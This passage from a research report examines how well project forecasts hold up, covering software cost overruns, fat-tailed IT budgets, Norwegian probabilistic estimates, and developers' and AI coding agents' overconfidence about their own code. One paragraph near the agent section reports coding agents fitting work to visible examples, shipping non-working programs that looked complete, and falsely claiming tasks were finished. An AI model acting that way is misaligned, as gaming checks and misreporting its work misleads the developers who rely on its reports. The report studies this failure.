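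Costs sometimes rise suspiciously soon after a project is approved. In a report on 31 large Norwegian road projects, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also cite, the average overrun was zero compared with the budgets set at the start of work, but 53% compared with the estimates parliament had seen when it decided whether to build. The projects' supporters may have understated the costs, but honest early estimates would produce the same pattern if they left out features that planners added later.

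Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that the choice of projects can produce average overruns even when the original forecasts are unbiased. This undermines an argument by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, and his colleagues that such overruns must be largely deliberate. They reason that honest errors should be spread more evenly around zero.

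Deliberate understatement also doesn't explain the experiments very well. The twenty professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project had no contract to win, yet all of them gave estimates that were too low. Habits from real bids may still have influenced them.

Training would not help estimators who deliberately understate, because they already know that their figures are too low. A customer could instead get an estimate from someone who gains nothing if the project goes ahead, or make the supplier pay for part of any overrun. Making the supplier pay assumes that the supplier knows the real risk, but the consultancy that offered to work unpaid beyond a 30% overrun evidently did not know it.

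### How customers choose projects

A software company manager complained to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, "We only win contracts when we have been overoptimistic." This pattern can arise even if nobody in the industry is biased. Suppose five equally skilled companies bid for a job that would take any of them 1,000 hours, and each gives an 80% range that extends 20% either side of its estimate.

| Company | Estimate (hours) | 80% range (hours) | Contains 1,000? |
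|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 640–960 | No |
| B | 900 | 720–1,080 | Yes |
| C | 1,000 | 800–1,200 | Yes |
| D | 1,100 | 880–1,320 | Yes |
| E | 1,200 | 960–1,440 | Yes |

The average estimate is right, and four of the five ranges contain the actual effort, so as a group the companies are perfectly calibrated. But the customer hires company A, the cheapest, and the job overruns by 25%. If every customer chose this way and the errors always had this pattern, every completed project would overrun and the hit rate would be 0%. The four good ranges would never appear in the records, because those companies wouldn't get the work.

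The effect is larger when there are more bids or more uncertainty. *Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, quotes an example by Smith and Winkler in which three options have the same true value and unbiased estimates. On average, the option that looks best is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations. If three companies estimate a 1,000-hour job with a standard deviation of 200 hours, the lowest estimate will on average be 170 hours too low.

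Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect with data on 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added unbiased random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then seemed to offer the best value. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30%, the chosen projects overran their estimated costs by about 15% on average, and at 0.5 by about 30%. Stricter selection made the average overrun larger. The chosen projects were still better value than the average proposal, so the customer had good reason to use the estimates.

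There is some evidence of the same effect in software. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, reports an experiment in which professionals estimated tasks and then completed them. According to his slides for a talk, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, twenty developers did the same five tasks, and lower estimates were more likely to be overrun. Because every developer completed every task, Jørgensen could also see how the high estimates turned out, which customers' records usually leave out.

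Evidence from real projects also fits the selection effect. According to the InfoQ article, underestimation is common when companies compete on price, but in-house development shows no such tendency. However, companies that compete on price also have more reason to understate their costs on purpose, and Jørgensen acknowledges that the field evidence has other possible explanations.

A low bid can be accurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recall asking seven companies to bid for the same project and then complete it. The lowest estimate was 18% of the median, and the company that gave it did good work, on time and within its estimated hours. Customers who automatically reject the lowest bid may turn away the most capable supplier.

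For some typical software contracts with five to ten bidders, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that adding about 15% to the estimate may offset the selection effect. If so, selection could account for roughly half of the 30% average overrun in the surveys. Selection can't explain why ranges for individual activities are too narrow at both ends, since customers don't choose those activities by price.

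Training developers to give unbiased estimates would not stop these overruns, because customers would still pick the estimates that happened to be too low. The overruns would be smaller if estimates were more accurate or customers cared less about price. A supplier can raise its own bids, but will then win fewer contracts. It also can't measure the problem from its completed contracts alone, because it has no record of actual effort for the bids it lost.

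## How well do forecasts of IT projects anticipate large overruns?

Forecasts of IT projects usually allow far too little for the largest overruns. In the biggest dataset, more than half of the projects finished within budget, but about one in ten cost more than twice its estimate, and a few cost many times their estimates. An average such as the 30% overrun in the surveys doesn't show this, because it could result from every project overrunning a little or from a few overrunning enormously.

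*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects. For one project in six, the average overrun was 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule. If every project counts equally, this sixth alone adds 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the other projects must have cost about 8% less than planned on average.

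Their next study, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), covered 1,355 public-sector projects that cost about $130 million on average. They reported that the typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than expected. But 18% of the projects overran their budgets by more than 25%, and the median overrun among these was 130%. On the normal curve the researchers used for comparison, fewer than 1% of projects would have gone so far over budget.

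Calling the zero overrun "typical" is misleading because it is the median for only the 31% of projects that ended near their budgets. Another 51% spent far less than planned, with a median of 75% less, so the median for the whole sample must have been well below zero. Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute the low spending to budget cuts. Finishing under budget isn't always a success, since a project that loses three quarters of its budget probably doesn't deliver what its sponsors forecast.

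### How a power law works

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, meaning that the median project finished on budget, and the mean was 1.8. The highest was about 280, for a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

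According to the journal's later *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (10.6%) cost more than twice their estimates. The original paper gives 26.5% for the second group, which is its share of the projects that went over budget, not of all projects.

The researchers concluded that the ratios above 2 follow a power law, a type of distribution with a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are far more common than on a normal curve. For projects above a threshold, the rule is:

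share with a ratio above *x* = (*x* ÷ threshold)^−*a*

The paper's exponent of 2.3 describes the height of the curve at each ratio. The exponent for the share of projects above a ratio is one lower, so *a* is 1.3. Since 2^−1.3 is about 0.41, about 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimates should cost more than four times their estimates. The same share applies at every further doubling.

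About 5% (10^−1.3) of the projects that exceed the threshold exceed ten times it. With a threshold of 2, about 5% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimates should cost more than 20 times their estimates.

On a normal curve, by contrast, each further step is much less likely than the one before. The table compares the power law with a normal curve centred on the estimate, with the same 10.6% of projects above 2.

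| Actual cost ÷ estimate | Power law, share of all projects | Power law, expected number out of 4,677 | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 10.6% | 495 | 10.6% |
| Above 4 | 4.3% | 201 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Above 8 | 1.7% | 82 | about 1 in a billion billion |
| Above 20 | 0.5% | 25 | less than 1 in 10^100 |

The power law implies that about one in 23 projects will cost four times its estimate, whereas a manager who relied on the normal curve would expect about one in 11,000. The power law may understate the most extreme cases, because the sample had more projects above a ratio of 10 than the fitted curve predicts.

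### Why a typical overrun is a poor guide to contingency

With a power law, the average depends heavily on the rarest projects. To see why, divide the tail into bands of 2 to 4 times the estimate, 4 to 8 times, 8 to 16 times and so on. Each band holds fewer projects than the one before, but they cost about twice as much relative to their estimates. When *a* is 1.3, each band holds 41% as many projects as the last, so it adds about 0.41 × 2, or 81%, as much to the average. The additions keep shrinking, and the average is finite:

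average ratio in the tail = threshold × *a* ÷ (*a* − 1) = 2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 8.7

If the other 89% of projects cost what their sponsors estimated on average, the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost across all projects would be 0.894 × 1 + 0.106 × 8.7, or about 1.8, which is what the researchers found.

If *a* were 1, every band would add the same amount, and below 1 each band would add more than the last. In either case, the total would grow without limit, so the distribution would have no finite average. Any real group of projects would still have an average, but its largest project would dominate it, and the average would tend to rise as researchers added more projects.

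For this reason, Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim that IT projects have no finite average overrun, but their evidence is weak. In their data, *a* falls below 1 only if the threshold is between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. The average is finite with a threshold of 2, and also with thresholds above 18.8, where the most extreme projects are. Those projects would determine whether the average was infinite, and there are too few of them to tell. Real costs also have a limit, because sponsors eventually cancel a project or run out of money.

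Even if the average is finite, a contingency based on typical overruns is too small. The median project in the sample needed no contingency, and the estimates usually included a contingency of at most 15%. If a company runs 100 projects estimated at $1 million each and sets aside 15% for each, it has a reserve of $15 million. But a mean cost of 1.8 times the estimate implies a total overrun of $80 million. A single project that costs 20 times its estimate would overrun by $19 million, which is $4 million more than the whole reserve.

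A company may have completed too few projects to learn the risk of a large overrun from its own experience. If each project has a 10.6% chance of overrunning its estimate by more than 100%, a company that has completed ten independent projects has about a one in three chance of never having had such an overrun. To judge the risk, it needs the distribution of overruns in many similar projects, which is the idea behind reference class forecasting.

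Flyvbjerg's group suggests that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part forces changes in others. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which an overrun in one random component spread to connected components. The resulting overruns roughly followed a power law, but only above a ratio of about 29. They also let a single component overrun by up to 280 times its cost, a figure they took from the worst project in the real data. The simulation shows that such chain reactions could produce a fat tail, but it doesn't show that they caused the fat tail in the real data.

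### Can the overrun figures be trusted?

Many of the projects in the 2022 dataset came from companies that volunteered their records. US federal agencies had to release records of 2,653 projects under freedom of information law, but the researchers had to ask companies for the rest. They approached 367 companies, and 29 agreed, including some suppliers with records from many clients. *Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects* (2020) says that earlier project research acknowledged the problem of sampling bias but did not address it.

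Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the bias probably makes overruns look smaller than they are. Companies that keep good records and share them may also manage projects better, and the dataset leaves out cancelled projects, many of which were presumably in trouble. This is plausible, but nobody knows how projects went at the 338 companies that did not take part. The researchers also checked whether tiny budgets, like the $1,500 one, had created the fat tail, but found similar tails in all three groups when they divided the projects by size.

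The size of an overrun also depends on the initial estimate. The 2022 study used the estimate in the final business case, usually the "most likely" cost. Adding up most likely figures gives a total that is too low, because tasks can run over by much more than they can run under. Jørgensen's *The world is probabilistic and skewed* gives the example of a project with ten features, each most likely to take 10 hours. Five supporting activities, such as testing, are each most likely to take 20% of the features' total. These figures add up to 200 hours, but in Jørgensen's model the project is equally likely to take more or less than 284 hours. The project would typically overrun by 42% even though every individual estimate was right.

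Many estimates don't have a clear meaning. When Jørgensen asked software professionals what they had meant by their effort estimates, 37% said the effort needed if almost nothing went wrong, and 27% said the most likely effort. Only 5% meant a figure they were equally likely to exceed or stay below. The final cost can be misleading too. *Government IT Projects* (2022) suggests that cutting a project's scope may help it finish within budget. The accounts would then show no overrun, even though the customer got less.

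These problems are much worse in the Standish Group's "Chaos" reports. The 1994 report classed only 16% of projects as successful. Jørgensen and Moløkken found in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that Standish described its main result inconsistently, sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate (an 89% overrun) and sometimes as a 189% overrun. Standish had also asked executives to share "failure stories", which would attract unusually bad projects. The figure did some harm as a benchmark, since a report on one project cited the supposed industry average of 189% to excuse a 146% overrun.

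Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the Standish figures did not reflect how those projects went. They also argue that the definitions encourage bad estimating. Standish counts a project as successful if it meets its original budget, schedule and specification, so managers can improve their results by padding their estimates.

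They also object that Standish's averages are meaningless because they combine forecasts with different, unknown biases. This partly applies to the 2022 study too, which combines budgets that hundreds of organisations negotiated internally. But bias would have to be enormous to explain the extreme cases. Deliberate understatement or competition on price could easily make a budget 30% too low, whereas a project that costs 20 times its estimate had a budget 95% too low.

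It is less certain that the tail is a true power law. The main alternative is a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which Jones fitted to SiP's task data. A lognormal also allows for very large overruns, but their probability falls faster as they get larger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the data consistent with a power law (p-values of 0.18 and 0.27) but not with a lognormal (0.02 and 0.03).

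These tests covered different parts of the data, since the power law started at a ratio of 2 and the lognormal at 10. A direct comparison also favoured the power law, but it included every project that was over budget. Nearly three quarters of those had not doubled in cost, so they fell outside the final power law's range. An earlier study of delays in 106 projects at one company had found a lognormal distribution. The choice of distribution hardly affects estimates of how often costs double or quadruple, because the sample has plenty of such cases. It matters much more for overruns of 50 or 100 times, where there is little evidence.

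### Budgets with stated probabilities

Most of these projects had only a single cost estimate, so the data show how often large overruns happened but not how likely the forecasters thought they were. Norway's large public projects do have stated probabilities. Since 2000, outside experts have had to review each project's cost analysis before parliament approves the money. *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) describes the two main figures this analysis produces. A project is estimated to have a 50% chance of costing no more than the P50 figure, which becomes its target, and an 85% chance of costing no more than the P85 figure, which becomes its total budget. The responsible department or agency holds the difference as a contingency.

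*State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports results for 94 projects, including roads, railways and buildings. On average, they cost 4.4% more than the P50 estimate. 41% cost less than P50, compared with the 50% expected under perfect calibration. A shortfall at least that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The budgets did somewhat worse, since 74% of projects stayed within them instead of 85%. If the projects were independent and every budget was exactly at P85, a figure that low would occur less than 1% of the time. The budgets therefore seem slightly overconfident, but they were far better calibrated than most developers' effort ranges.

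In *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik (2021) evaluated cost estimates for 69 large Norwegian government projects and found that the P50 estimates were quite accurate and unbiased and that the ranges were reasonably well calibrated. However, the ranges did not help to identify the projects with more uncertain costs. A government can use such ranges to set its total reserve, but not to decide which project needs closer supervision.

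Few of Norway's large public projects are IT projects. Svejvig (2025), in *PROGRAM DENMARK*, gives draft figures for IT alone and compares them with Danish projects:

| IT projects | Number | Mean cost overrun | Median | Largest | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, large | 13 | 2% | −3% | 84% | 4 |
| Denmark, large, 1996–2017 | 8 | 110% | 84% | 313% | 6 |
| Denmark, large, 2017–2024 | 6 | 80% | 26% | 402% | 5 |
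| Denmark, smaller, 2018–2024 | 62 | 12% | 2% | 178% | 36 |

Norwegian projects appear to overrun much less than Danish ones, but the samples are tiny. One Danish project overran by 402%, which accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points in the average overrun for the newer large projects. The other five overran by about 16% on average. None of the 13 Norwegian projects doubled in cost, but even if each had the 10.6% chance of doubling from the 2022 dataset, there would be almost a one in four chance that none did. The two countries also add contingency to their budgets in different ways, so their overruns aren't fully comparable.

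The Norwegian system may still deserve some of the credit. The reviews account for less than 0.2% of project costs, according to Welde, and large overruns are rare across all types of projects. But Welde also warns that costs often rise before parliament makes its decision, when the increases don't yet count as overruns, and that some very large current projects are in trouble. One university building is 84% over budget. The system has also not kept IT projects on time. Svejvig found that the Norwegian ones finished 29 months late on average, about the same as the large Danish ones.

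Probabilistic forecasts can still be poorly calibrated. *Production forecasting*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas fields, found that the probabilistic forecasts companies used when deciding to invest were optimistic and overconfident. The cost estimates may have been better because of the independent reviews, or because construction costs are easier to predict than the output of an oil field.

None of these datasets reports AI projects separately, and the largest one ends in 2014. AI projects may have different overruns, especially if their teams can't tell at the start whether a model will work well enough. The Norwegian record is therefore evidence that people can estimate the costs of large projects well, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies do.

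### Forecasts of benefits

Forecasts of a project's value seem to be worse than forecasts of its cost. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) quotes a McKinsey and University of Oxford review of more than 5,400 IT projects, each costing over $15 million. On average, the projects ran 45% over budget and 7% over time, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Value is harder to measure than spending, so the 56% is probably less reliable than the 45%.

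Often nobody can check a benefit forecast properly. Jørgensen examined more than 100 cost-benefit plans for Norwegian IT projects, and none explained whether the estimated benefit was a best case, a most likely figure or an average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried to collect forecast and actual benefits for their dataset, but analysed only cost, effort and schedule.

Some benefits also depend on spending outside the IT project. The Norwegian government agency DFØ explains in *Spredt nytte konkret kostnad* (2026) that technology brings larger benefits when an organisation also changes how it works. Training staff and adapting to new processes often add large costs. A business case that counts the full benefits but only the cost of the software therefore looks better than it should.

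Online experiments give much clearer evidence about smaller product changes. A company randomly shows users either the current version of a website or a new one, then compares a measure it chose in advance, such as how often people click. Teams at Microsoft built features they believed would be useful. In slides on the company's experiments, Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of these ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it significantly worse.

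The success rate seems to be even lower for products that companies have already improved a lot. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021), which reviews such work for use in education, reports that 70% of promising ideas failed overall, and 80% to 90% failed in well-optimised systems. A team that thought each of its ideas would probably work would therefore be much too optimistic.

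These rates do not directly test calibration, because the teams did not state probabilities. A team might sensibly test an idea with a 20% chance of success if the test requires few resources and a success would be valuable. Some ideas that made no significant difference may also have had benefits too small for the experiment to detect.

It is hard to predict which ideas will be most valuable. The same review reports no strong correlation between the effort needed to program an idea and its value, and small changes to Google's colour scheme were worth over $200 million a year. A company that tests each change separately can keep only the few that work, but the buyer of a large IT system usually has to commit most of the money before anyone can measure the benefits.

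## Can developers and AI coding agents tell when their own code will fail?

Developers and AI coding agents both tend to be too confident that their own code will work, and neither is good at telling which parts will fail. Most of the evidence on developers is old and consists of yes-or-no judgements. The evidence on agents is recent and includes stated probabilities, so it gives a clearer measure of the error.

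A team can rarely review every change thoroughly, so it has to choose which ones to review most closely. For that choice, discrimination (telling risky changes from safe ones) matters more than calibration.

### Predicting trouble with a task

*Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2002) studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company, each working on one task. Once a maintainer had understood the specification, the researchers asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" They urged the maintainers to say yes only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very low. After each task, they asked whether any such problems had occurred.

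The maintainers said yes for 33 tasks, and 10 of these (30%) ran into major problems, which is not a very low risk. The rate was only slightly higher for the other 21 tasks, 8 of which (38%) had major problems.

The researchers compared these answers with a crude rule that predicted major problems for any task of at least 75 lines of code. The rule also flagged 21 tasks, so the two sets of warnings are easy to compare.

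| | Maintainers | Size rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks with major problems | 8 of 21 (38%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Other tasks with major problems | 10 of 33 (30%) | 8 of 33 (24%) |
| Wrong predictions | 23 | 19 |

The comparison was a little unfair to the maintainers. The rule used the number of lines the maintainers changed, which nobody knew in advance, and the researchers chose the 75-line limit using the same 54 tasks. They report that any limit between 50 and 100 lines would have worked about as well. The rule's lead is also small enough to be due to chance.

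Someone who predicted "no problems" for every task would have been wrong 18 times, less often than either the maintainers or the rule, but would have missed every task that went badly.

Experience did not seem to improve the predictions. Maintainers who had worked on an application for longer ran into fewer major problems with it, but they were no better at predicting them. With only 54 tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement. *The prediction ability of experienced software maintainers* (Jørgensen, Sjøberg and Kirkebøen, 2000) had reached a similar conclusion from a full set of 109 tasks that included these 54. Experienced maintainers' confidence deserved more trust than beginners' only when the task was a small, simple correction.

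### Labelling changes as risky

*An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) followed more than 450 developers of mobile-phone software for a year. When they submitted a change, they could label it risky, meaning it needed extra review or testing, or not risky. They labelled about 40% of their changes, more than 7,000 in all. Of the changes they called "not risky", 3.1% introduced a bug.

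The researchers describe this as being right 96.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't show that the developers could recognise a risky change. If 3.1% of all changes introduced bugs, the developers would have done equally well by labelling changes at random. If the overall rate was 10%, their labels were quite useful. The researchers could not publish the overall rate or the rate for changes labelled "risky", for confidentiality reasons. The rate for "risky" changes would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the extra review may have removed some of the bugs.

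Developers tended to miss bugs in changes that were linked to others, for example by relying on code that a colleague had just modified. Linked changes made up 71% of the "not risky" changes that introduced a bug, but only 7% of those that didn't. Together with the 3.1% bug rate, these figures imply that about 23% of the linked changes labelled "not risky" introduced a bug, compared with 1% of the others. If the company had reviewed every linked change, reviewers would have seen 71% of the changes with missed bugs by checking only about 9% of the "not risky" changes.

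Developers also meant different things by "risky", even though the company had given everyone the same definition. Application teams tended to use the label only for large changes, while the user-interface team used it for changes of any size that might affect other code. A statistical model that used facts about each change, such as its size, explained only 4% of the variation in the labels. Adding the developer's identity raised this to 33%. When two developers' warnings differ, the difference may therefore reflect how each developer uses the label more than how risky the code is.

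### Why people trust their own work

In the spreadsheet experiment described earlier, students working alone put their chance of an error at 18%, when it was actually 86%. Panko also had 45 students build the same spreadsheet in groups of three. The groups put their chance of an error at 13%, and four of the fifteen groups (27%) made one. The groups were slightly more confident than the students who worked alone, so their estimates were much closer to the actual rate only because they made fewer errors.

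People may underestimate such risks partly because they don't realise how quickly small chances add up. In a second experiment, Panko asked students for the chance that they would make an error in a single cell of a spreadsheet. Their average answer was 12.5%. If errors in different cells are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* cells is:

1 − (1 − 0.125)^*n*

One of the two spreadsheets needed 42 cells, which gives a 99.6% chance of at least one error, and the other needed 25, which gives 96.5%. Yet the students' average estimate of that chance was 49% before they started and 38% after they finished. Panko suggests that they became more confident because they had found and corrected some errors, though they could equally have taken those errors as a sign that others remained.

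Jørgensen and Sjøberg saw a similar mistake in early results from follow-up studies with software professionals. Some developers left very unlikely problems out of their risk estimates, even after seeing that such problems were common when taken together. If a task can go wrong in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, at least one will happen about 40% of the time.

Developers may also overestimate how much they test their code. For *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2019), Beller, Gousios and colleagues collected data from the code editors of 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years. The engineers believed they spent half their time on tests, but they spent about a quarter. Half of them did no testing in the editor.

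The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could only observe work inside the editor, and developers also test by hand, from the command line and on company servers. The evidence of overconfidence is also indirect, because testing time isn't a forecast of failure. But a developer who tests half as much as intended will probably leave more bugs than expected.

### How agents rate their own chances

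AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so their developers have to decide which of an agent's changes to check. If agents could tell when they had failed, a company could automatically accept the changes an agent was confident in and have a person review the rest. This procedure would let faulty code through if the agents were overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. A typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. A solution counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests.

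For each task, one agent wrote the code and a second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it and after it was finished. In another version of the final review, they told the second agent to look for faults before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
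|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All nine averages were much too high. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All nine Brier scores were also worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%. The best score was 0.26, for Claude's estimates after a search for faults, and the worst was 0.77, for Gemini's advance estimates.

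Seeing the finished code can make an agent more confident for no good reason. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because it expected the exact name of the setting to be hard to find without an outside reference. After the work, the reviewing agent found the code plausible and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed the tests.

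A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The overconfidence doesn't come from models favouring their own code. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave GPT's code the higher average estimate. GPT's averages were 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's, and Gemini's were 91% for GPT's code and 72% for its own.

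The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it. In ordinary use, an agent can often run at least some tests, which should make its final estimate more accurate. The results therefore show how well agents judge code by reading it, and a careful developer would do more than read.

### Doubts during the work

The agents became less confident as they worked. A quarter of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58%. By three quarters, it had fallen to 17%, below the actual success rate of 27%. The size of the drop would not have helped a developer decide which attempts to stop early. GPT's and Gemini's estimates fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, and Claude's fell slightly further on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points).

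When an agent's estimates fall from far too high to too low, they are about right on average at some point in between, so the agent can look well calibrated by accident. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated and actual success rates among tasks with similar estimates. Claude's calibration error was 0.19 halfway through the work and 0.24 after a search for faults. GPT's was 0.19 three-quarters of the way through and 0.30 after a search for faults. The search for faults therefore gave the best calibration among the estimates made before and after the work, but not among all the estimates in the study.

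### Does looking for faults help?

An agent that looks for faults sometimes finds a real one. One task was to make a library catalogue return an extra piece of information about each book. The standard reviewer gave the one-line change, which looked sensible, an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. The reviewer that searched for faults had given it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave the information out.

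Across all three models, standard reviews rated 72% of the failed changes as at least 70% likely to succeed. Searching for faults reduced this share to 45% but raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents.

But when most attempts fail, any instruction that lowers an agent's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the agent learns nothing about the code. This seems to be what happened with GPT. Searching for faults lowered its average estimate by 12 percentage points on failed attempts and 11 on successful ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed attempts and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, so these two may have found some real faults. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

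### Useful rankings with the wrong probabilities

Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination with a score called AUROC. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order of the estimates matters, so an agent that halved every estimate would get the same score.

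For GPT, the researchers also tried using the higher of two estimates, one made before the work and one made after a standard review. The result shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

| GPT's estimate (actual success rate 35%) | Average | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the first two estimates below | 79% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
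| Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| After a standard review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| After a search for faults | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The method with the best discrimination was also the worst calibrated, and the best-calibrated method had the worst discrimination. A team with time to check only half of GPT's changes should use the method that discriminates best and check the changes with the lowest estimates. But if the team used those estimates to predict how many changes would work, it would expect 79 successes out of 100 and get 35.

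A larger test might rank the methods differently, because the researchers' margin of error on each discrimination score was about 0.12 in either direction. Even 0.68 is a modest score, since it means a failure would look safer than a success in about one comparison out of three.

Kaddour and colleagues also applied a common statistical correction to the estimates GPT made after a standard review, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. That is much lower than the error after the search for faults, and the correction requires only records of past results, not a longer review. But it doesn't change the order of the estimates. That order was only slightly better than random, so most of the corrected estimates must be close to 35%. They would help a manager predict the total number of failures, but not identify the individual failures.

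Models that look for defects in other people's code have the same limitation. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested seven fairly small models in *Beyond Confidence* with three common corrections, including the one that worked for GPT. The corrections often improved calibration but did not consistently help separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Some wrong predictions still had high confidence, so a company that reviews only the uncertain cases would miss them.

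None of the models was very good at one of the tasks, spotting security vulnerabilities. The best classified 64% of the test functions correctly. About 54% of the functions in the whole dataset were vulnerable, so a model that labeled every function vulnerable would have been right more than half the time. Larger models may well do better, but they would still need to rank the vulnerable functions near the top.

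### Are newer agents better judges of their work?

The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old, and more capable ones have replaced them. A model that succeeds more often may appear better calibrated even if its estimates are no better at separating its successes from its failures. For example, an agent that gives every task a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 percentage points if it solves 35% of them. A successor that gives the same estimates but solves 75% of the tasks is perfectly calibrated, though its estimates still don't show which quarter of its work is wrong.

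On general questions, the calibration of language models depends strongly on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people.

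In one of these tests, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the real chance of success was 10%. Models designed to reason step by step were much better calibrated on the test as a whole, with an average calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others. However, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study were newer than these and still badly overconfident about code, so good calibration on general questions may not carry over to programming.

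Agents can also be overconfident without stating a probability, by submitting work that fails. *Confident and Wrong (2026)* compares how often coding agents submit a solution with how often the solution passes the tests. Between GPT-5 and Gemini, the agent that submitted more often solved fewer problems. The agents also tended to repeat the same wrong fix, so a developer who runs an agent several times and trusts the most common answer could be misled.

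An October 2026 test, *AgentSWE (2026)*, suggests that coding agents still misreport their results. The agents had to build other agents that met a written requirement. They often fitted their work to the examples they could see, and some delivered programs that looked complete but did not work. They also claimed to have finished tasks when their own records showed they had not. We can't tell from these claims how well calibrated the agents' probability estimates would be. But because the records contradict the claims, a separate program could check one against the other before a developer accepts the work.

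## What do accident and incident investigations show about earlier risk estimates?

Accident investigators sometimes find that an earlier estimate of the risk was far too low. In several well-documented cases, the estimate was low because the analysis left out what later went wrong. Post-incident reviews are one of the few ways to compare an estimate of a rare disaster with what happened. But because they are written only after failures, they can show how such estimates go wrong but not how often.

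### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, which starts from a hazard, such as too high a dose, and works backwards to the smaller faults that could cause it. The analyst gives each fault a probability and combines the probabilities. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^−11, and of it selecting the wrong mode (electrons or X-rays) at 4 × 10^−9. AECL did not justify either figure in its report.

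Leveson and Turner give no unit for these probabilities. If they were hourly, and all eleven machines had run continuously for five years, the chance of at least one wrong-mode error would have been about one in 500.

AECL reached such low figures by considering only hardware. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The analysis therefore covered only computer errors caused by faulty components or random disturbances, such as electrical noise. The figures might have been right for those faults, but they were almost no guide to the danger to patients. AECL had relied on software for safety functions that independent hardware performed on the previous model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 turned out to have related software problems, but its hardware safeguards had prevented injuries.

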